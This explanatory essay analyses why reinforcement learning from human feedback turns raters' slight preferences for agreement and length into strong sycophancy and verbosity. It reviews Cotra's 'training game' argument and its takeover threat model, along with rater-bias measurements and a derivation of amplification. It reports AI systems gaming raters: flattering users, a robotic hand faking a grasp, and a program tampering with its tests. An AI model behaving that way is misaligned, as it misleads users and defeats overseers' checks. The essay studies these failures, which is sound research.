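# Sycophancy and Length Bias as a Test of Whether Accurate Raters Prevent Gaming of Human Feedback

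## The claim that accurate raters leave little reason to game them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Usually, a person reads a language model's two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the model to write more of what people pick. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models whose makers relied on RLHF. The method is attractive partly because judging an answer can be easier than writing one, and much easier than defining in advance what a good one would be.

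Models trained on human feedback tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users, endorse their views or flatter them at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. They also tend to write longer answers than is useful (length bias). Raters do favor agreement and length, but often only slightly. Between two answers of equal merit, they may pick the agreeable one or the longer one a little more than half the time, and the finished model may then agree or ramble most of the time.

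How a slight bias in people becomes a strong bias in a model is a puzzle with some bearing on AI safety. One hope for training on human feedback is that if raters are right often enough, a model gains almost nothing by exploiting their weaknesses. Researchers can measure sycophancy and length bias, so they can use them to test that hope.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a model of that feedback, and training the language model against the fitted model. The starting model has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. A *rater* is anyone whose choice between two of the model's answers becomes training data, including a user who clicks a thumbs-up.

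Raters are slow and expensive, so the developer trains a *reward model* to stand in for them. The reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a number, the reward. The standard way to fit it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Fitting a reward model means choosing rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters split evenly between two answers, the difference in reward is zero. If 55 in 100 prefer A, it is about 0.2, and if 98 in 100 do, it is about 3.9. Similarly, if answers that agree with the user score on average 0.2 higher than answers that are otherwise alike, agreement has a *reward gap*, written δ, of 0.2. When the reward model accurately reflects its raters' choices, a slight preference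 becomes a small reward gap, so fitting itself does not amplify the preference.

Next comes optimisation. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards whatever scored well. Left to run freely, this tends to end in strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point, and what the algorithm maximises is

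$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π₀. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The KL coefficient τ (β in many papers) is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. A small τ penalises divergence only weakly, so the optimisation is strong. The effect of a given reward gap on behaviour depends on the size of the gap relative to τ.

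Two common variants still rely on raters' choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of answers to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the answer the rater chose and lowering that of the answer the rater turned down, both relative to the starting model. An answer's implicit reward is τ times the log of how much more probable it has become. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples N answers to a question, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With N at 100, an answer must outscore 99 others, so a feature that raises the reward model's score even slightly will appear more often among the winners than among the candidates.

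In each version, the signal is approval. According to Casper and colleagues, a reward model learns what people rate highly, which can differ from what is good, and training can exploit the difference. They count this among the method's fundamental limits. *Gaming* here means that a model earns higher ratings through features that please raters without making the answer better. The word does not imply intent on the model's part.

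### The argument from accuracy

The raters' *error rate* is the share of comparisons in which they choose the answer that is worse by the standard they were meant to apply. Suppose it is 2 per cent and, for simplicity, that a model earns one point whenever a rater approves its answer and nothing otherwise. A model that always answers honestly then earns 0.98 points per question. No model can earn more than 1.00, so gaming the raters can add at most 0.02 points per question.

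Even the small reward available for gaming is hard to get. A model that panders gains a point if the rater is mistaken on that question and loses one if the rater knows the truth, so pandering helps only where the rater is more likely wrong than right. Raters are wrong on 2% of questions. The model would need an unusually strong cue to raise that chance above 50%, and it would have to learn the cue on top of everything it needs to know to answer honestly. Honesty is a single rule that works on nearly every question, so training should find it first and then have little left to improve. The KL penalty should also help, since a small gain in reward would not justify moving the model further from its starting point. If all this is right, the benefit of better raters is predictable, because halving their error rate halves the reward for gaming.

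This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in discussions among alignment researchers, but nobody in the exchanges described below states all of it. The closest version is second-hand, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022), which reports conversations with people who thought that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy for training to find, and that training might keep to it even if gaming earned somewhat more reward.

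The claim's first premise is doubtful for hard tasks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This result casts doubt on an error rate of 2 per cent, although it doesn't measure error rate in the sense used here. Someone who overlooks half the mistakes in each of two summaries may still pick the better summary most of the time.

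A case in the same survey casts doubt on a later step in the argument. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, where it looked as though it was grasping it. It learned this by trial and error, without modelling its raters' psychology, because the raters made the same mistake each time they saw the same kind of picture. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs in the same direction on a recognisable kind of answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, has long held that human raters' mistakes are largely of this type. The requirement for a sign that the rater is wrong may therefore be easy to meet when errors cluster, even though the arithmetic made it look demanding.

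The arithmetic also leaves out comparisons between two correct answers. Raters could pick the correct answer over the wrong one 98 times in 100 and still prefer the longer of two correct answers 55 times in 100. That preference would not lower their measured accuracy, but it would add a bias toward longer answers to every such comparison.

### Cotra's reply: the honest model earns much less

In her post, Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a company that trains a very capable model, called Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, with only the most obvious safety measures. She argues that this would likely lead to an AI takeover. As part of that argument, which bears on rater accuracy, she compares how much reward an honest model would get in training with how much a model would get by doing whatever raters reward, a strategy she calls playing the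 training game.

In an appendix, she considers whether telling the truth might be more natural than lying, since people find elaborate lies tiring to keep up. If honesty earned almost as much reward as gaming, she writes, an effect like this might tip a model toward honesty, though she thinks that is far from certain. But she expects the honest policy to earn "significantly less reward", because people have large blind spots and biases in how they reward things. She adds that most people are rarely in situations where lying would benefit them greatly, and that those who are, such as undercover agents, often lie despite the difficulty.

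She has several kinds of blind spot in mind. Raters hold false beliefs and mark down anyone who contradicts them. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, for example, would have received more reward for keeping quiet about heliocentrism. They also reward a pleasant manner, just as customers tip a charming barista more. And they underrate certain harms, particularly those that are unlikely but severe, or that are small for each person but affect many people.

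These examples show that gaps exist, but not how large they are on the questions that make up a real training set, and Cotra offers no measurement. Rater accuracy ranges widely, from a medieval church ruling on astronomy, which is close to the worst case, to a schoolteacher marking sums, which is close to the best. If the disagreement were only about the size of the gap, researchers could measure it, and the answer would vary from task to task.

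But her post also contains an argument that hardly depends on the size. Honesty, she writes, can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could recognise that dishonesty would earn more reward. A few such situations are enough to make watching for them the better strategy. If developers somehow removed them all, the two strategies would earn the same reward, so training would still not favour honesty. She thinks it rash to count on deep learning being powerful enough to produce a world-changing model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more.

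Cotra does not regard everyday gaming of this kind as a catastrophe. She says that if gaming only ever nudged a model towards white lies, or towards answers that suit the rater's politics, the harm would be of a kind that employees and advertisers already do. That is a fair description of sycophancy. But her word "marginally" is a guess about the size of the effect, and the behaviour of trained models puts that guess in question.

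In the comments under the post, several readers questioned Cotra about the mechanism. One, writing as TurnTrout, asked what would do the selecting, since designers would be unlikely to discard an impressive model because it missed a reward at one step. Cotra answered that she had meant gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters a little after each batch of examples. The distinction matters for small biases. A manager choosing between two finished models may well overlook a difference of one per cent. Gradient descent has no such built-in threshold, so even a small difference in reward can shift the parameters, although noise can hide the difference and training may stop before the model has changed much.

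Another commenter, Not Relevant, came closest in the thread to the optimistic claim. Not Relevant argued that a model learns early on a set of habits that please people, and that these habits keep working as the model grows more capable. The pressure to adopt reward itself as a goal is then "very weak", because doing so would make a difference only in cases of operator error and other rare accidents. Cotra disagreed. She thought that a model would face continuous pressure to do slightly better by telling raters what they want to hear and covering up small shortcomings, and that in almost every complex task it could gain a little by being less than fully forthright. Not Relevant called this "pretty convincing".

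The two were arguing about whether training would produce a model motivated to pursue reward as such. Sycophancy doesn't require that motive. On Not Relevant's account, a model could pick up a habit of agreeing with people early and keep it, so one could side with Not Relevant on the motive and still expect a lot of flattery. The same commenter also made a point that supports the optimists more than the original one did. Some research suggests that a network that has already reached good accuracy won't move on to a better rule, even a simpler one. If that holds for preference training, a model that is honest and nearly always rewarded for it might stay honest and never earn the last 0.02 points.

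### How far better rating could close the gap

A further exchange under the post treated the reward gap as something developers could shrink. One commenter pointed out that the reward lost by answering honestly depends on how people assign rewards. The naive rule rewards each answer according to how probable the rater thinks it is, which penalises honest answers wherever the rater is wrong. The commenter suggested asking many questions and penalising any *set* of answers with a simple property that the raters would consider wildly improbable.

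An example shows why this might work. If raters believe each of 1,000 unrelated statements with 90 per cent confidence, and that confidence is well calibrated, about 100 of the statements are false. A truthful model will therefore contradict the raters about 100 times, while a flattering model will agree with them every time. By the raters' own estimate, the chance that all 1,000 statements are true is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁶. The raters can therefore detect the flattery from the uniform agreement, even though they can't tell which answers are wrong.

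The commenter acknowledged that this fails in practice, because it assumes that the world behaves like a random draw from people's beliefs, and real biases violate that assumption. A more modest option, which applies the argument from accuracy directly, was to train only on questions whose answers the raters are extremely sure of. The model would then get no training on anything people are unsure about, which may be where its help would be most useful. The commenter also doubted that training would favor honesty even if the gap were small. Everyday questions are full of loose human concepts, so to answer them correctly a model has to learn how people think, which is also what it needs to exploit their mistakes.

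Cotra accepted that the problem was not obviously impossible to solve. She said her claim of a big gap applied to naive training, and she listed things that might narrow it: giving raters AI assistants, staging debates between models, and checking whether a model answers different versions of a question consistently. She expected these methods to shrink the gap but probably not close it. Combined with other advances, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, she thought they might be enough for training to favour honesty overall. Her position here is more moderate than the post's, and she concedes that the size of the gap matters to some extent.

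In the post, Cotra is more pessimistic about one popular remedy. Some researchers hope that with a broad enough mix of raters, individual biases will cancel out. Cotra allows that this could make a model less sure whom it is dealing with, and so less manipulative in some cases. But she notes that a model can be fairly confident that certain tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Averaging over raters removes the biases they don't share, but if most people like being agreed with, the averaged ratings will still favor agreement.

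Karnofsky (2022), who was Cotra's colleague, builds on her analysis in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* One goal he gives developers is "accurate reinforcement", which means rewarding the behaviour they want without ever unwittingly rewarding the model for deceiving its judges. His example of failure is a program that seems to work but has quietly tampered with its test environment to look better than it is. If the tampering raises the score, training strengthens the model's tendency to look for tricks that supervisors miss.

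Most of the methods Karnofsky lists are ways to make a judge more accurate. Developers can split a hard task into pieces small enough for the judge to check, or have two models argue opposite sides in front of the judge. They might draw on a model's internal state as well as its output. They might also put a great deal of effort into every judgment, which Karnofsky thinks is most feasible where a model can learn from very few examples.

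He also suggests compensating for imperfect judges by punishing hard-to-detect misbehaviour far more heavily when they catch it. If a trick earns one point when it goes unnoticed and supervisors notice it one time in twenty, a penalty of more than 19 points makes it a net loss on average. This works only for tricks that supervisors sometimes catch and recognise as tricks. Flattery tends not to meet the second condition, because a rater who warms to an agreeable answer can see everything in it and still approves.

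Karnofsky writes that perfectly accurate reinforcement could, in theory, remove one of the main sources of risk in Cotra's account, the active rewarding of manipulation and deceit. Cotra and the optimists agree that there is nothing to gain from gaming raters who never make errors. They disagree about raters with an error rate of 2 per cent, or a lean of 55 to 45, and real raters are more likely to be like these.

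### What each view predicts

If the size of the incentive governs behaviour, slight biases in raters should produce slight drift in the model. Suppose raters choose the agreeable one of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, and the starting model agrees with users in half of its answers. The trained model should then agree in about 55 per cent of its answers, perhaps a little more. Reducing the raters' preference to 52 times in 100 should undo most of that increase. Further training against the same reward model shouldn't change much, because the model will already be getting the small extra reward available for agreeing.

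If the outcome depends instead on the direction and consistency of the incentive, the same 55 raters in 100 could produce a model that agrees nine times in ten. Every update would slightly favour agreement, only the KL penalty would counteract this, and the result would depend on how hard the developer optimises. The drift should then grow as τ falls or N rises, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. This is *amplification*, a change in the model's behaviour that is large compared with how far rater choices depart from an even split. The raters' error rate would also be the wrong measure of this risk. Raters who chose at random one time in ten would make many more mistakes than raters with a slight, consistent preference for agreement, but only the consistent preference would make the model drift.

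Under both views, a model should change little if the penalty is heavy enough, so finding little drift under weak optimisation does not favour either view. The informative experiments keep the raters fixed and increase the optimisation.

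## How strongly raters prefer agreement and length

Measurements of real raters are close to the invented example of a rater who picks the agreeable answer 55 times in 100. Researchers can make these measurements using the comparisons that developers collect for training, without training a language model themselves.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 judged each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, polite, concise or funny. Two of the features concerned agreement, namely whether an answer matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and whether it matched those the user had implied.

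They then used the features to predict the crowdworkers' choices with a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if GPT-4 found no difference. The regression estimates the weight αᵢ. This is the reward model's formula from the previous section with the difference in reward split into 23 parts, so the weight on agreement estimates the reward gap δ when everything else is equal. On pairs not used to fit it, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

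No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. All else equal, agreement therefore raises that chance from 50% to at most about 56%, which is a reward gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger when Sharma and colleagues left out some of the data or one of the features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, so the crowdworkers were rewarding both honesty and agreement.

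But the agreement feature covers more than sycophancy. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, an answer that respects this is better, and GPT-4 would mark it as fitting her stated preferences. The regression doesn't separate that case from one where the answer endorses her mistaken view of vaccines.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They gathered 41,783 examples from three datasets in which the user made at least one claim. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled the claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and so on. On 299 test items, the model's judgement of whether an answer had agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

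In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people ask questions and vote between two models' answers. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values.

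The breakdown by type of claim is more revealing than the totals:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have similar totals, but the HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured agreement mostly where the user had a point, while Chatbot Arena voters favoured it most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like agreement. That seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for HH-RLHF, but the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is about as clear a preference for flattery as one could expect. The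 figures are also not adjusted for other differences between the answers. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways.

### Comfort in personal advice

Much flattery involves no claim that anyone could check. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study people asking for advice about their relationships, moods and quarrels. They define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's *face*, sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. Their framework, ELEPHANT, uses a language model to look for behaviours such as emotional validation, hedged and indirect language, and acceptance of the user's framing.

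They applied it to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping with a situation that called for change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the work covers four datasets and finds differences that are statistically significant but small.

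Some of this preference may be harmless, since a rater who prefers good advice that opens with "that sounds hard" to the same advice without it has not been gamed. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy over several turns of conversation, points out that ELEPHANT's validation score responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that judges of this type also sometimes counted sympathy for a third person in the story as validation of the user.

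### Correct answers against persuasive wrong ones

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one answer was plainly worse. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and half written by GPT-4 and checked by an author. They sorted these into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when seen from space.

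In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer corrects the user and explains why. The other agrees with the user, and is persuasive because it is the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without the internet or any other way to check facts. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used in training Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, also usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

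This experiment measures how often crowdworkers are fooled more than how much they like agreement. They weren't the user, so the sycophantic answer flattered someone else. The wrong answer always agreed with the user, so every mistake counted as a choice for sycophancy. The experiment does show how a systematic error could arise. If users bring their misconceptions to a model and raters can't spot the hard ones, the raters' mistakes will favour answers that confirm what users already believe. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and admit that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

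### Length

A preference for length is easier to measure, since anyone can count words. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer of two answers was the preferred one. In WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions, it was preferred 55.7% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. It was highest, at 63.1%, in a dataset called RLCD, but no person chose between those answers. A model wrote them under different prompts, for instance one asking for unhelpful outputs, and the prompt determined which answer counted as preferred. The paper describes all three datasets as only slightly imbalanced, although the models trained on them became much wordier.

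Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, also found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. But several of these datasets don't simply record human choices. In one, a version of Anthropic's data, GPT-4's answers replaced the originally preferred ones. The pattern is therefore better evidence of what reward models learn from than of what people prefer.

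The human study in the same paper is more useful here because it partly controls for length. Twenty-five people who work or do research in the technology industry compared GPT-4's ordinary answers to 805 questions with answers GPT-4 wrote when told to be concise or detailed. Hu and colleagues then repeated the comparison, replacing each ordinary answer with one GPT-4 had written to roughly the same length as the concise or detailed answer.

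| Answer under test | Wins against GPT-4's ordinary answer | Wins against an answer of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

The detailed answer's win rate was 11.6 points above an even split against the ordinary answer, but only 6 points above against an opponent of similar length, so around half of its advantage disappeared once length was roughly equal. Win rates for detailed answers by two other models, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, also fell by between 4 and 6 points in the matched comparison. The concise answers lost to ordinary answers nearly nine times in ten, a far stronger preference than any in the training datasets. They still lost about seven times in ten to opponents that were just as short, so something besides brevity must have counted against them. GPT-4 may leave out different things when asked for only the crucial points than when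 asked to fit a word limit. Hu and colleagues also warn that writing to a set length can alter an answer's quality, so the matched comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length.

They argue that raters prefer longer answers because these usually hold more information. As evidence, they show that an answer repeated three times lost to a single copy. But the judge in that test was GPT-4, which doesn't always choose as people do. When comparing two answers on whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 picked the long-winded one and the human judges picked the short one.

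### What makes a preference modest

These preferences all look modest, but they are measured in different ways. A win rate near 50% means the feature rarely decides which answer wins. A small regression weight means the feature adds little once other features are equal. A small gap across a whole dataset may only mean that few of its pairs differ in the feature.

Imagine two datasets of 100 comparisons. In the first, one answer is always more agreeable than the other, and it wins 53 times. In the second, 90 pairs are tied for agreeableness, and in the remaining ten the agreeable answer wins eight times. Both datasets have a gap of 6 points. But tied pairs carry no information about how much agreement is worth, so a reward model learns that from the pairs that differ. In the first dataset it would find a reward gap of about 0.12, and in the second about 1.39. Nor does it help much that such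 pairs are rare in the second dataset, because the model in training can write agreeable answers as often as it likes. (Ten pairs would make for a very noisy estimate, but real datasets are thousands of times larger.)

To compare the measurements, it therefore makes sense to drop the ties and convert each win rate into the reward gap it would imply if nothing else differed between the answers:

| Feature | Dataset | Source of the choices | Win rate, ties excluded | Implied reward gap |
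|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Agreement | Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| Agreement | Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| Length | WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Length | Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| Length | RLCD | No human choice | 63.1% | 0.54 |

Ties explain only part of the low figure for Community Alignment. Its win rate is still the closest to 50% when ties are excluded, so its annotators do seem to care less about agreement.

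These rough numbers probably overstate the preference for agreement or length itself, because agreeable and longer answers are sometimes better answers. Sharma and colleagues' regression removes some of this overstatement by holding truthfulness and other qualities constant, and it gives a lower figure for HH-RLHF, at most 0.24. But a regression weight can also mislead in the other direction. A flattering answer tends to be friendlier and more optimistic too, and an additive model like theirs adds up the weights of all these features, so the total effect of flattering may differ from the weight on agreement alone.

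### Mistakes, tastes and better answers

A rater who picks the more agreeable or the longer of two answers may simply have made a mistake, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they believed a persuasive defence of a misconception. Such mistakes count towards the rater error rate, and better-informed raters with more time and access to references should make fewer of them.

A rater may know that an answer flatters her and like it anyway. Choosing it is an error if she was told to pick the more accurate answer, but if she was told to pick the one she liked better, her error rate is zero however much she enjoys flattery. Developers don't always make the standard clear. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, while a Chatbot Arena voter may just choose the one they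 prefer. Arena voters' large preference for answers that agree with invalid moral claims could come from people who thought they were in the right or from people who wanted to hear that they were. The votes look the same in both cases, but giving raters better information would only help with the first.

Finally, the rater may prefer the longer answer because it is better. This must often be true on Stack Exchange, since a technical answer that covers the difficult cases will be longer than one that doesn't. The rater's choice is then correct, but it can still lead to gaming if the reward model learns to reward length instead of completeness, because padding then earns reward too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same worry about agreement. A dataset full of valid claims gives raters good reason to prefer answers that agree, and a model could learn from it that agreeing with users earns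 reward in general.

### What pooled data can hide

An average over many comparisons can hide much stronger preferences in some of them. Community Alignment's overall gap of 1.5 points combines a gap of +4.1 for valid factual claims with one of −7.7 for unsupported claims users made about themselves. When the user's claim was consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points to 16.3 on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

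Researchers can find these differences because the text of each conversation shows what the claim was. Differences in the raters' own condition are harder to find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stress or after long exposure to distressing material. If a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability p_s, then what the reward model learns from is the average over all the states in which people did the rating:

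$$\bar{p}(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[\,p_s(y \succ y')\,]$$

Suppose 80% of comparisons come from rested raters who have no preference between a soothing answer and a blunt one, and 20% come from raters near the end of a gruelling shift, who pick the soothing answer 75% of the time. Overall, the soothing answer is picked 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55% of the time, and a slight preference shared by all raters would produce the same rate. Collecting ten times as many comparisons under the same conditions would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The usual check of whether raters agree with one another may not help either. If they all work the same shifts under the same pressure, they may lean the same way and so appear reliable.

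Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis. Their paper contains definitions, five testable predictions, an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from ranking ordinary answers. The mathematics is sound whatever causes the shift, but it is not yet known whether tired or distressed raters prefer more soothing answers.

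Existing datasets are poorly suited to answering this question. They often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit workload, breaks and what the rater had been reading beforehand. The proposed audit can instead examine the writing of publicly available models for signs such as early and intense emotional validation. These signs would be weak evidence about the raters, since a model could have learned the same style from a simple preference for warmth or from its pretraining text.

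## How training turns a small preference into a large change in behaviour

Excluding ties, people in the last section's datasets picked the more agreeable or the longer answer 52% to 60% of the time. A model trained on their choices might become slightly more agreeable, or agreeable nearly all the time. The outcome depends on how large a reward gap their choices produce and how optimisation acts on that gap.

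### From rater choices to a reward gap

The formula that links rewards to choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse. If answers with some feature win a share P of comparisons against otherwise similar answers, the reward gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

This gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning, or log-odds. A win rate of 55% gives the gap of 0.20 mentioned earlier. Near 50%, each extra percentage point adds only about 0.04, but the gap grows faster as the win rate approaches 100%, reaching 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

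Developers use this quantity directly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the log-odds that raters would prefer one summary to another, then used its output as the reward.

Real answers don't have a single win rate, because some agreeing answers are much better than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what determines the average gap in that case. They sort the possible answers to a question in which the user reveals a false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. They assume that the reward model has unlimited data and can give any answer any reward.

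Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter for the gap, for the same reason that tied pairs did not count in the last section. Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds over mixed pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one, both sampled from the starting model, and P(y₁ ≻ y₀) is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. They prove in Theorem 4 that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive. The proof also gives the stronger result that the average reward gap equals B. Fitting the reward model minimises a loss with two parts. One comes from the raters' own inconsistency, which no reward model can reduce, and the other measures how far the predicted probabilities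 are from the true ones. The second part is zero only when the predictions are exact, and the reward for one answer minus the reward for another is then the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second.

The average log-odds can be negative even when the overall win rate is above 50%. Suppose nine in ten of a model's agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The rest are fawning, and raters prefer those to a correction only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections. But the tactful answers have log-odds of +0.41 and the fawning ones −3.89, so the weighted average is −0.02, and the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close to 100% the overall win rate is, provided raters reject the rare disfavoured answers consistently enough.

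Real choices won't fit the formula exactly. Raters may, for instance, prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, and no set of rewards can reproduce a cycle like that. Shapira and colleagues build an example around such a cycle in which B is +0.32 and the average gap after fitting is −0.07. Their Theorem 5 limits how badly this can go wrong. If ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between b and 1 − b, then

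$$\text{average reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{b(1-b)}$$

When b is 10%, an average error of one percentage point can reduce the gap by at most 0.11, so a B of 0.20 still guarantees a reward for agreement. An error of two points can reduce the gap by up to 0.22, so the gap may well stay positive but is no longer guaranteed to. The theorem is therefore useful for small preferences only if the reward model predicts its raters very accurately.

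B measures a preference for the user's side, whichever side that is, so it can be positive for users with opposite opinions. Balancing a dataset to cover both sides of every dispute does not remove this preference, because a reward model can learn from both halves to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

### From a reward gap to behaviour

The optimiser maximises average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the model could take on any distribution of answers, the best one for this objective would be

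$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, a tiny shift of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, which requires r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. The optimal model keeps everything the starting model could write, and reweights each answer exponentially by its reward. (Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/τ, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.)

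Now suppose that an answer that agrees with the user earns reward c + δ and any other answer earns c. Optimisation multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by e^((c+δ)/τ)/Z, and that of every other answer by e^(c/τ)/Z. Dividing one by the other removes c and Z. The odds of agreement, meaning the share of answers that agree divided by the share that don't, therefore change by a simple factor:

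$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = e^{\delta/\tau} = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

As the right-hand side shows, optimisation multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/τ. Raters who pick the agreeing answer 55 times in 100 have odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22. At τ = 1, the model's odds of agreeing therefore rise by a factor of 1.22. At τ = 0.1 they rise by 1.22 to the tenth power, which is 7.4, and at τ = 0.05 by 1.22 to the twentieth power, which is 55. DPO leads to the same factor because, at its optimum, the implicit rewards of the two kinds of answer differ by δ.

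The table shows what happens to a model that agreed in 10% of its answers before training.

| Raters pick the agreeing answer | Reward gap δ | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 0.08 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% of the time | 0.20 | 12% | 45% | 86% |
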